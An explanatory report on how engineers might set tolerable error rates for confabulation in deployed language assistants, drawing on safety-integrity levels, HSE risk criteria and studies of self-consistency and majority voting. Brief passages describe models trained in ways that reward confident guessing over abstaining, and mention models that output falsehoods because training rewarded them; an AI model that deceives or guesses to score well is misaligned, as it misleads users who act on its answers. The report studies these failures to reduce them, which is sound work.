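# Setting tolerable failure rates for confabulation in deployed language assistants

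## Confabulation and tolerable failure rates: the basic terms

Language assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary prose. Some of their answers are false. When researchers asked ChatGPT about the dietary requirements for ainovirine, an HIV drug, it said patients could take the drug with meals or on an empty stomach. The official instruction is to take it on an empty stomach. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* describes the exchange and warns that such errors may increase side effects and cause treatment to fail.

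Safety engineers set limits on how often brakes, valves and fire alarms may fail, either per number of uses or per million hours. For an assistant, the tolerable failure rate would be the highest error rate that is acceptable for a stated use, given the harm that people tolerate there. The error rate is the share of answers in which the assistant presents a false statement as fact. Some researchers count single claims or whole conversations instead of answers, so a rate is hard to interpret without its unit.

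### Why the same question can bring different answers

Behind each assistant is a language model, a program that its developers have fitted to a very large body of text. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Engineers call this sampling. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

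p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

This procedure doesn't check statements against a record of facts. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains to life scientists that the model predicts plausible continuations, so a fluent and confident answer can still be wrong. Many assistants now search the web or a database first and add what they find to the model's input. That helps, but the model still composes its answer by drawing tokens.

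Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model continues the words "Patients should take ainovirine" with "on an empty stomach" 70% of the time and with "with or without food", which is false, 30% of the time. Of ten patients who ask, about three will get the false instruction, worded as confidently as the true one. Operators can set the software to always pick the most likely token. This makes the answers more repeatable but does not ensure that they are true. If the false continuation were the more likely one, all ten patients would get it.

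Real assistants' answers to the same prompt can vary widely. *User Beware*, a 2026 case series on drug doses for patients with impaired kidneys, gave each prompt to six assistants three times. The recommended daily dose varied between runs by an average of 50% for OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians, and 469% for ChatGPT. Of the three possible pairs of answers to each prompt, an average of 2.25 were identical for OpenEvidence and 0.5 for ChatGPT. Sampling may not explain all of this variation, since an assistant that searches can also find different pages each time, but doses this far apart for the same patient cannot all be right.

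### What counts as a confabulation

Confabulation is the term the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers for the errors usually called hallucinations. The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses it for cases in which AI systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content" in response to a prompt. The term also covers output that departs from the user's input or contradicts something earlier in the same context. Some commenters had objected to NIST that "hallucination" attributes human traits to machines. "Confabulation" does this a little too, since neurologists use it when a patient fills gaps in memory with invented events.

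This broad definition covers any false answer that the system presents with confidence, whatever the cause. But whether an answer counts as false can depend on the reference used to check it. In *User Beware*, Claude's doses agreed with the primary research literature in 69.3% of cases, but with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many pharmacists use, in only 27.7%.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation more narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the software's random draws. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, it sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes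 KRAS G12D, which is not.

Farquhar and colleagues also devised a way to compute arbitrariness. A program collects several answers to one question, ten in their main experiments, and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, −Σ p(g) log p(g), where p(g) is group g's share of the probability. In the simplest version, which just counts answers, ten answers with one meaning score zero, an even split between two meanings scores about 0.69, and ten different meanings score about 2.3. One model they tested named Portugal every time they asked which country has fado as its national music. The same model gave a different function for the protein STARD10, which transports lipids, in each of the answers they print.

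The narrow definition leaves out several kinds of false answer that a user could not tell apart from a confabulation:

- **Copied errors.** The training text contains a common misconception, and the model reproduces it consistently.
- **Outdated knowledge.** Training text ends at a cutoff date. If a guideline changes afterwards, an assistant without a search tool will go on giving the old advice, which was correct when someone wrote it.
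- **Deception.** A model may output a falsehood because its training rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues put the word "lies" in quotation marks here, but they treat the mechanism as a separate one.
- **Faulty reasoning.** The model lacks a sound way to work out the answer, and it fails whenever that kind of question comes up.

Some cases are hard to classify. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, but the word has one. The answers vary, as the narrow definition requires, yet they are never right, because the model handles text as tokens and has poor access to single letters. Engineers would want to know whether the failure is random or systematic, because many of their calculations depend on that distinction.

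Farquhar and colleagues offer indirect evidence of how large a share of errors is arbitrary. They scored each detection method by how well it ranked wrong answers above right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own method, which can detect only arbitrariness, averaged 0.790, while a rival method that can in principle learn to detect any kind of error averaged 0.687. They infer that arbitrary errors were a principal category. However, the models they tested date from 2023, and the mix of errors may well have shifted since. Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford statement (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones.

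A limit on false answers has to cover confabulation in the broad sense, because a patient who takes a drug wrongly on an assistant's advice is no better off if the assistant gives everyone the same wrong answer. The narrow sense is useful for finding the cause of an error or detecting it by asking the question again.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace confident falsehoods to two stages of a model's development. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. The researchers prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on an easier task, sorting valid statements from random false ones. For arbitrary facts, this minimum rate is roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays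 appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors, though it applies to the model before developers correct it in later training. In the second stage, grading undoes part of that correction. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, which means declining to answer or replying that the answer is not known. A guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none, so developers who choose models by their test scores end up choosing models that guess. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew, three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

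### Hazard, harm, risk, failure, demand and exposure

Engineers distinguish several ideas that people treat as the same in everyday speech. A hazard is something that can injure someone, such as a moving bicycle. Harm is the injury itself, such as a broken wrist. Each squeeze of the bicycle's brake lever is a demand on the brake, and it is a failure if the bicycle does not slow down. Exposure is the extent to which people are where the hazard can reach them, so a rider in city traffic has more exposure than a rider in an empty park. Risk combines the likelihood of an event with the severity of its consequences, which is also how NIST defines it for AI.

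Some invented figures show how the terms fit together. A commuter squeezes the brake lever 20,000 times a year, and the brake fails once in 100,000 squeezes, or once every five years. If something is in the bicycle's path on one squeeze in fifty, the commuter can expect a collision from brake failure once in 250 years. That risk is low for one person, but a city with 10,000 such commuters and the same brakes can expect 40 collisions a year.

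With an assistant, a question is a demand and a confabulation is a failure. The hazard is a false instruction that somebody might follow. Exposure depends on how many people ask and how many of them act on the answer without checking it. NIST likewise says the risk arises when users believe false content and act on it or pass it on. Harm is harder to define for an assistant than for a bicycle. NIST points out in a note that harm presumes a baseline, a situation that the harmful thing makes worse. For the patient with the HIV drug, the baseline could be the printed leaflet or no advice at all, and the same false answer does more harm when measured against the leaflet.

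Computer scientists do not always use these words as engineers do. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, defines "hallucination risk" as the probability that a model's output contains a hallucination, given an input drawn at random from a particular mix of questions. Engineers would call this an error rate, because it does not account for severity. Under this definition, the figure depends on both the model and the mix of questions, so it will change if people start to ask about other things.

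Errors can differ enormously in severity even when the error rate is the same. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity limit for a lift. A less clear-cut example is OpenEvidence, whose doses agreed with the primary literature in 94.3% of cases in *User Beware*, the best result of the six assistants. Yet a dangerously high drug dose is among the errors in UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Anyone setting a tolerable failure rate therefore has to specify the use it applies to. Engineers do this for machinery with graded bands of permitted failure probability, called safety integrity levels.

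### Why the target is rarely zero

Nobody can build a bicycle brake that never fails, so the only way to eliminate the risk of hitting someone is not to ride. More inspections and a second cable make failure rarer, but each step costs more than the last and removes less risk. No finite number of tests can prove that the failure rate is zero.

Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but such a model is useless. Figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) give an idea of the trade-off between avoiding errors and answering questions, using results from SimpleQA, a quiz of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure.

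| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini answered almost every question and was two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it made nearly three times as many errors. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained more often but was still not dependable, since more than half of its answers were wrong. Developers can reduce errors further by setting a confidence target below which the assistant should abstain, but more questions will then go unanswered.

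Researchers disagree about whether a hallucination rate of zero is possible in principle. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, a result summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, which presumably includes "I don't know". OpenAI counts only confident falsehoods, which an assistant could avoid entirely if it could always tell when it was about to produce one.

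People who deploy assistants have mostly accepted some errors. The stated goal in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* is to reduce risk through layers of safeguards, and Fraunhofer IKS's *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability* describes the work as a search for acceptable trade-offs in a given use. Zero errors remains a sensible target where the hazard is easy to remove. For example, an assistant cannot invent an instruction if it answers every patient's question about how to take a drug by showing the official leaflet and adding nothing.

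For everything else, a limit such as one false answer in ten thousand is worth having only if four questions have good answers. Does the method engineers use to derive such limits for brakes and valves also work for language assistants? How can anyone measure the rate of false answers in real use? Which harms rise and fall with that rate? Who may accept the residual risk (the risk that remains after all protective measures) when the people who bear it may ask the assistant about anything?

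## How engineers turn a tolerable risk into a number for one component

Engineers start with the amount of harm that society tolerates in a year, list the hazards that could cause it, trace the chain of events from each hazard to an injury, and give each component a share of the permitted risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes roughly this sequence. It treats setting the tolerable level of harm as a key challenge, because engineers, companies, regulators and the public all have to take part. That level also depends on context. The same aircraft can have a different tolerable risk in airline service than in military service, and the Wright brothers accepted more risk than people accept from flying today.

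### From deaths per year to one shutdown system

In a simple example with invented figures, the owner of a chemical plant with a gas tank wants the nearest resident's risk of death from the plant to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year.

1. The plant has ten hazards that could kill the resident, and the owner gives each of them an equal share of the risk. The risk of death from a burst tank may therefore be at most 1 in a million a year.
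2. One burst in ten would kill the resident, who is often out. The tank may therefore burst at most once in 100,000 years.
3. The pressure in the tank rises too high once every five years, and each time an electronic shutdown system has to close the inlet. It may fail at most once in 20,000 demands, since 20,000 demands take 100,000 years.

The formula for the last step, given in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, is

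PFDavg = h / d

where PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, h is the tolerable rate of the hazardous event and d is the rate of demands. For the tank, 0.00001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

The owner chose to divide the budget equally. If the other nine hazards were cheap to control, the owner could give the tank half the budget, and its shutdown system could fail five times as often. The list of hazards may be incomplete. Engineers search forwards, from a faulty part to the accidents it could cause, and backwards, from an accident to its possible causes. But *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, points out that no technique guarantees a full list. An eleventh hazard that nobody had thought of would add risk beyond the owner's budget.

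### Where the tolerable risk comes from

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which it revised in 1992. The document gives three levels for an individual's risk of death.

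| Risk of death per year | Meaning | A comparable risk, according to HSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should bear for much of their working lives | The riskiest ordinary jobs, such as work at a mine face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable, with precautions kept up | Electrocution at home |

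"Tolerable" and "acceptable" mean different things here. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit and trust that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

HSE's figures reflect the risks people already accepted and what engineers could achieve, as well as a view of what is right. HSE set the limit for workers at about 1 in 1,000 after looking at offshore oil, mining and roofing, and concluding that this was the most any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. It then judged that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times lower. Michael Barnes, who led the later inquiry into a nuclear station at Hinkley Point, proposed 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark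 for new nuclear stations, partly because they could broadly achieve it.

Other organisations have set different limits. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists 1 in 100,000 for existing facilities in the Netherlands, 1 in a million for new ones there, and 1 in 1,000 for the Canadian Dam Association. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes the British figures as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks and notes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, but HSE took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk.

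HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident with 50 or more deaths at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from the risk that ministers judged just tolerable at the industrial installations on Canvey Island. HSE cautions that the limit may not suit even burst dams or crowded stadiums, so it would be a poor guide to an assistant that gives thousands of people in different places the same bad advice.

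HSE still uses this framework for its own decisions, but does not offer it as guidance on what companies must do. British law requires even a company that stays under the limit to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this making a risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's test from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

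No court has said exactly what "grossly" means. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has no formula either, but for high risks it starts from a factor of 10, a suggestion from the Sizewell B inquiry (*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*, 2024). An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would justify spending up to £100,000 on a precaution that would prevent £100,000 worth of harm. A factor of 10 would justify up to £1 million. Under the ALARP principle, the tolerable failure rate for an assistant would be a ceiling. An operator whose assistant stayed below it would still have to add another safeguard if one were cheap and effective.

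Engineers can avoid choosing a tolerable number of deaths by requiring that a new system be at least as safe as the one it replaces. *Safety* gives a stricter example, in which people might accept a delivery robot on the pavement if it has far fewer accidents than human operators do. Applying the rule requires a record of how often the old system caused harm, and somebody has to decide what the old system was. Suppose pharmacists on a telephone line give a wrong dose once in 2,000 answers, while patients who search the web come away with a wrong dose one time in 20. An assistant that is wrong once in 200 answers would fail the test against the pharmacists but easily pass it against the web search. It might also attract far more questions than the telephone line did, and would then cause more harm in total even at the same error rate.

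### Safety integrity levels and one in a billion

Once engineers know how often a safety function may fail, they look up its grade, called a safety integrity level (SIL), in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Lundteigen and Rausand list the four SILs and their ranges in *Concepts and Requirements*. The ranges apply to random hardware failures.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
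|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The per-demand column is for functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as the tank's shutdown system, which would need SIL 4. The per-hour column is for functions that act more often or all the time. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) explains that the columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because the standard rounds the 8,760 hours in a year up to 10,000. A function that works continuously at SIL 2 should therefore have less than one dangerous failure in 100 years.

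Brazendale (1995) traces the standard to a 1981 HSE booklet on microprocessors and fuller HSE guidelines from 1987, which led to demand for a standard that any industry could use. The tenfold bands are convenient, but their boundaries, such as 1 in 1,000, don't match any natural threshold. Redmill also points out that nobody can test software for long enough to show that it meets the stricter figures. For software, the level mainly determines how rigorously developers have to work. The choice of methods for each level rests on value judgements, and a team can follow all the prescribed methods and still miss the target failure rate.

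Other standards use similar labels for different things. A 1994 guideline for car software set the level by how hard the car would be to control after a failure, and described acceptable failure rates with phrases such as "very remote". It gave no numbers, on the grounds that such low software failure rates could not be measured with confidence. A "level 3" in that guideline therefore does not mean the same thing as SIL 3 in IEC 61508.

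In aviation, the limit depends on how bad the outcome would be. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) tabulates the figures from a US Federal Aviation Administration circular. A failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, may have a probability of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The probability of a catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, has to stay below 1 in a billion per flight hour.

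The usual explanation of that last figure starts with the accident rate. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion per flight hour. The hundred was a round guess, unlike the accident rate, which came from records. If regulators had assumed a thousand such failures, each share would have been one in 10 billion.

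### A tolerable error rate for dose questions

The same arithmetic works for an assistant that answers questions about medicine doses. The example below rests on four assumptions, picked to keep the sums easy:

- The assistant answers one million dose questions a year.
- Whoever sets the limit tolerates one serious harm a year from its answers.
- When the assistant gives a wrong dose, somebody acts on it without checking 1% of the time.
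- A wrong dose that somebody acts on does serious harm 10% of the time.

The tolerable error rate is the tolerated number of harms divided by the number of harms there would be if every answer were wrong:

tolerable error rate = tolerated harms ÷ (questions × share acted on × share harmful)

= 1 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 1 in 1,000

Working forwards confirms the result. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the assistant gives 1,000 wrong doses a year. People act on ten of them without checking, and one person is seriously harmed.

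*User Beware* found that even OpenEvidence's doses departed from the primary literature in 5.7% of cases. At that error rate, and under the same assumptions, a million answers would contain 57,000 wrong doses and lead to 57 serious harms a year. The comparison is rough because the prompts were only about patients with impaired kidneys, and a departure from the literature is not always a mistake.

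This table shows how far we can trust the figure of 1 in 1,000. Each row changes one assumption tenfold and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Value used | Tolerable error rate if ten times higher | Tolerable error rate if ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per year | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Tolerated serious harms per year | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Wrong doses acted on unchecked | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
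| Of those, share that do serious harm | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

If any assumption is off by some factor, the limit is off by the same factor, so the least certain assumptions add the most uncertainty. The operator can count the questions, and the tolerated harm is a decision. The two percentages are the least certain, because estimating them requires finding out what people did with wrong answers and what happened to those people afterwards. The share of wrong answers acted on may also rise as errors become rarer, since people may check less. If both percentages are ten times higher than assumed, the limit tightens to 1 in 100,000.

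If all four assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten in the unfavourable direction, the limit becomes 1 in 10 million. If all four are wrong by the same factor in the favourable direction, the formula permits ten wrong answers per question, so the assistant could get every dose wrong and still meet the limit. Engineers cannot use a calculation with such a wide range of results to certify that an assistant is safe, but they can use it to see which facts are worth collecting first.

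A fixed limit on harms per year also becomes stricter as more people use the assistant. If ten times as many people use it, its error rate has to fall to a tenth, even though ten times as many people benefit. A limit on each person's risk avoids this. If 100,000 people each ask ten dose questions a year, the tolerable error rate gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm that year, and this chance stays the same when more people join.

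However, an average can hide people who face much more risk. Nuclear regulators usually consider the most exposed member of the public, such as someone living at the site boundary. For the assistant, this might be a patient on many medicines who asks 1,000 questions a year and so has a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm a year. If one serious harm in ten were fatal, that patient's annual risk of death would be 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit for the public. HSE meant that limit for industrial plants, but the comparison shows how a rate that looks strict on average can leave some users close to the most risk regulators tolerate.

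The per-demand column of the SIL table covers only functions that have to act once a year or less, so it doesn't apply to this assistant, which gets about 114 questions an hour. Looking up 1 in 1,000 in that column would wrongly place the assistant on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. At its limit, the assistant would give a wrong dose about every nine hours, while even SIL 1, the lowest grade, permits at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The assistant would miss that grade even if only the one wrong answer a year that does serious harm counted as dangerous.

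### What an independent check is worth

Engineers seldom rely on one component to meet the whole safety requirement. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, SIL 3 is the highest level that process plants use for systems like the tank's shutdown system, so the owner would probably look for a second safeguard rather than try to build a SIL 4 shutdown system. Suppose the tank also has a mechanical relief valve that fails once in 100 demands. The tank now bursts only if both safeguards fail, so the shutdown system may fail once in 200 demands instead of once in 20,000, which lowers its requirement from SIL 4 to SIL 2. Engineers in the process industry call this kind of calculation "layers of protection analysis".

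An extra layer can also do more good than a better component. *Safety* gives an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if a thick tank does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A relief valve lets the gas out before the pressure gets that high, so even a tank with thinner walls can be safe.

For the assistant, a second layer could be a program that compares every dose with a drug database and withholds the answer if the dose is outside the permitted range. Assume that it catches nine wrong doses in ten. The language model's own target is then

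0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

The model would produce 10,000 wrong doses a year, the program would stop 9,000 of them, and users would see the same 1,000 as before. The target for answers that reach users stays at 1 in 1,000. The program would also withhold some correct but unusual doses, leaving those questions unanswered.

This calculation assumes that the program catches the model's mistakes as reliably as it catches wrong doses in general. Redmill stresses that multiplying or dividing probabilities this way requires a very strong argument that the failures are independent. Nuclear engineers have learned how easily one cause can defeat several layers of protection. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators misread the signals from the reactor and deliberately suspended the emergency cooling, their most essential safety system. Analysts of nuclear plants therefore adjust their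 estimates for common-cause failures.

A common cause is easy to imagine for the assistant. Suppose that one in five of the model's wrong doses comes from an outdated guideline, and that the drug database contains the same outdated guideline. The program misses all of those errors, as well as one in ten of the others:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The program now lets 28% of the wrong doses through, so the model's target tightens from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 280. Improving the program in other ways would help only a little. Even if it caught all the other errors, it would still miss a fifth of the wrong doses, so the model's target could never be looser than 1 in 200.

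A second language model is also a doubtful check because it may have learned the same misconceptions from much the same text. To measure how well a check works, an operator should run it on wrong doses that the assistant has actually given and count how many it misses. Invented errors could make the check look better than it is, because they would not include the mistakes it shares with the assistant.

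## Whether a wrong answer is a random or a systematic failure

The failure probabilities in the SIL table apply only to random failures, which occur by chance, as when a relay in the tank's shutdown system wears out and sticks. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design and occurs whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. If a programming mistake makes the shutdown system misread any pressure above 99 bar, it will do so every time. The difference matters when giving a language assistant a share of a risk budget, because the two kinds of failure have different remedies. A second relay helps if the first one wears out, but a second copy of the faulty program doesn't help, because it will misread the same pressures.

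### Why IEC 61508 sets no failure probability for software

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, quotes the standard's definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it.

Engineers can run a thousand relays until they fail and expect the next thousand to fail at about the same rate. They can't do this with a programming mistake, because they don't know it exists until they find it, and then they correct it. IEC 61508 holds that nobody can accurately predict the rate of systematic failures, so it sets numeric targets only for hardware and relies on development rules for software. If a team follows the rules, assessors treat the remaining faults as rare enough to ignore.

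A language model doesn't fit neatly into either the random or the systematic category. It is software, but no line of code makes it give a wrong dose, so a reviewer can't find the fault by reading the code. The National Academies describe an image classifier that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but had come to rely on snow in the background. It would presumably misclassify a dog in the snow every time, which makes the failure systematic although no programmer made a mistake. An assistant also draws its words at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, which looks more like the random failure of a worn relay.

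### A share of the random-failure budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband of the train maker Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland propose counting an AI system's errors as random failures. They argue that machine learning fits a function to data much as a statistician fits a line to points. A different sample would have given a slightly different function, so the system's errors are a matter of probability. Safety standards require predictable behaviour, and an AI system can be statistically predictable even if nobody can say what it will do in a particular case. Braband and Schäbe conclude that AI systems should be allotted part of the tolerable failure rate that engineers normally reserve for hardware.

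IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe argue that this advice applies to AI that corrects faults or reconfigures a control system after something has gone wrong, not to AI that is part of the control system from the start.

Their worked example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. In each group the measurements follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The program calls an object "right" if its measurement is above a threshold z. The probability that it calls a left object "right" is

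α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the left group and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose that this is the dangerous mistake. The program has to estimate m and σ from a sample, so Braband and Schäbe replace both with pessimistic values. Each of these has a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough. The probability of a dangerous failure then becomes α + 2γ.

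SIL 1 allows a failure probability of up to 0.1 per demand. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm:

0.1 = 0.05 (hardware) + 0.05 (algorithm)

0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

Braband and Schäbe leave the calculation for SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, to the reader. If the shares stay the same, α has to fall to 0.000025, or one left object in 40,000. The threshold then has to lie about four standard deviations above the left group's mean, compared with about two at SIL 1. Unless the sample is enormous, it has hardly any data that far out, and the engineer has to assume that the bell curve still holds there. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that their example is academic because it takes the true distribution as known. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for a language model.

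They see two ways to avoid such calculations. Either the AI needs no SIL, because its mistakes cannot seriously hurt anyone, or a simpler conventional system, which has the necessary SIL, checks every dangerous decision and blocks the bad ones. The program that checks doses against a drug database is a rough version of the second approach. This approach works only where somebody can define a dangerous answer in advance, which is feasible for doses but much harder for advice about divorce or chest pain.

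The sorting program's errors are also hard to call random, because once the program has learned its threshold, it always gives the same object the same label. The probability α is the chance of encountering an object that it mislabels. Each of those errors is systematic under the definition in IEC 61508.

### Two assistants that are wrong 1% of the time

Imagine two assistants that both give wrong answers 1% of the time. The erratic assistant has a 1% chance of error on every question, whatever the question is. The consistent assistant always gets the same 1% of questions wrong and is always right about the rest. An operator now has each of them answer every question three times and takes the majority answer. If the draws are independent, and any two wrong answers count as a wrong majority, the erratic assistant's error rate becomes

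3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The consistent assistant's error rate is still 1%, because it gives the same wrong answer three times.

| | Erratic assistant | Consistent assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong after a vote of three | 0.03% | 1% |
| Asked twice: one answer right, one wrong | 1.98% | 0% |
| Asked twice: both answers wrong | 0.01% | 1% |

A test can tell these assistants apart if it asks each question twice, but not if it asks only once. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) works out what can be learned from two answers per question when each question has two possible answers. If the model is right more than half the time, and mixed pairs (one right answer and one wrong) are more than twice as common as pairs with no right answer, then taking a majority vote of three answers is certain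 to improve accuracy. Whether or not those conditions hold, the vote can change accuracy by at most half the share of mixed pairs.

An operator who finds one of the consistent assistant's errors can fix it permanently by writing a correction for that question, but the erratic assistant has no particular question to correct. However, the erratic assistant's users share the risk evenly, whereas the consistent assistant gives a wrong answer to every patient who asks about an affected drug, every time they ask.

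### What happens when researchers ask again

Real assistants make both kinds of error, and the mix varies a good deal. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models questions about science and trivia. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers to the same question and called the error self-consistent if all of these meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The models date from 2024, but if the pattern holds for later ones, a growing share of the errors that remain as models improve will be ones that repeating the question cannot detect.

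Tan and colleagues also tried the entropy method of Farquhar and colleagues, which looks for disagreement between answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Farquhar and colleagues had warned that the method was weak at detecting self-consistent errors.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used models to stand in for individual voters and ran each model five times. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error for the worst-represented group.

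Voting can fail even when every draw is independent. If a model prefers a wrong answer to a question and gives it 60% of the time, a majority vote of three will be wrong about 65% of the time, and a larger vote will be wrong more often. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers such preferences explain. They estimated GPT-4.1's preferences on each question from some runs, simulated independent draws with those preferences, and compared the result with other runs. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on a multiple-choice science test and 59% to 78% on a mathematics competition with open answers. For five models with downloadable weights, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement, although the researchers sampled those models differently.

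*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test of whether models can check mathematical solutions step by step. Majority voting cut one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores on altered problems from 76% to 32%. Voting was more useful with models trained for the task.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) offers good evidence on the other side. It describes a system that splits a long task into small steps and samples answers to each step until one leads by a set number of votes. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 1% of the time and the right one otherwise, and the required lead is four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million steps. A million steps without an error is then quite achievable. But if the model is more likely to give a wrong answer than the right one at even a single step, the whole task would fail.

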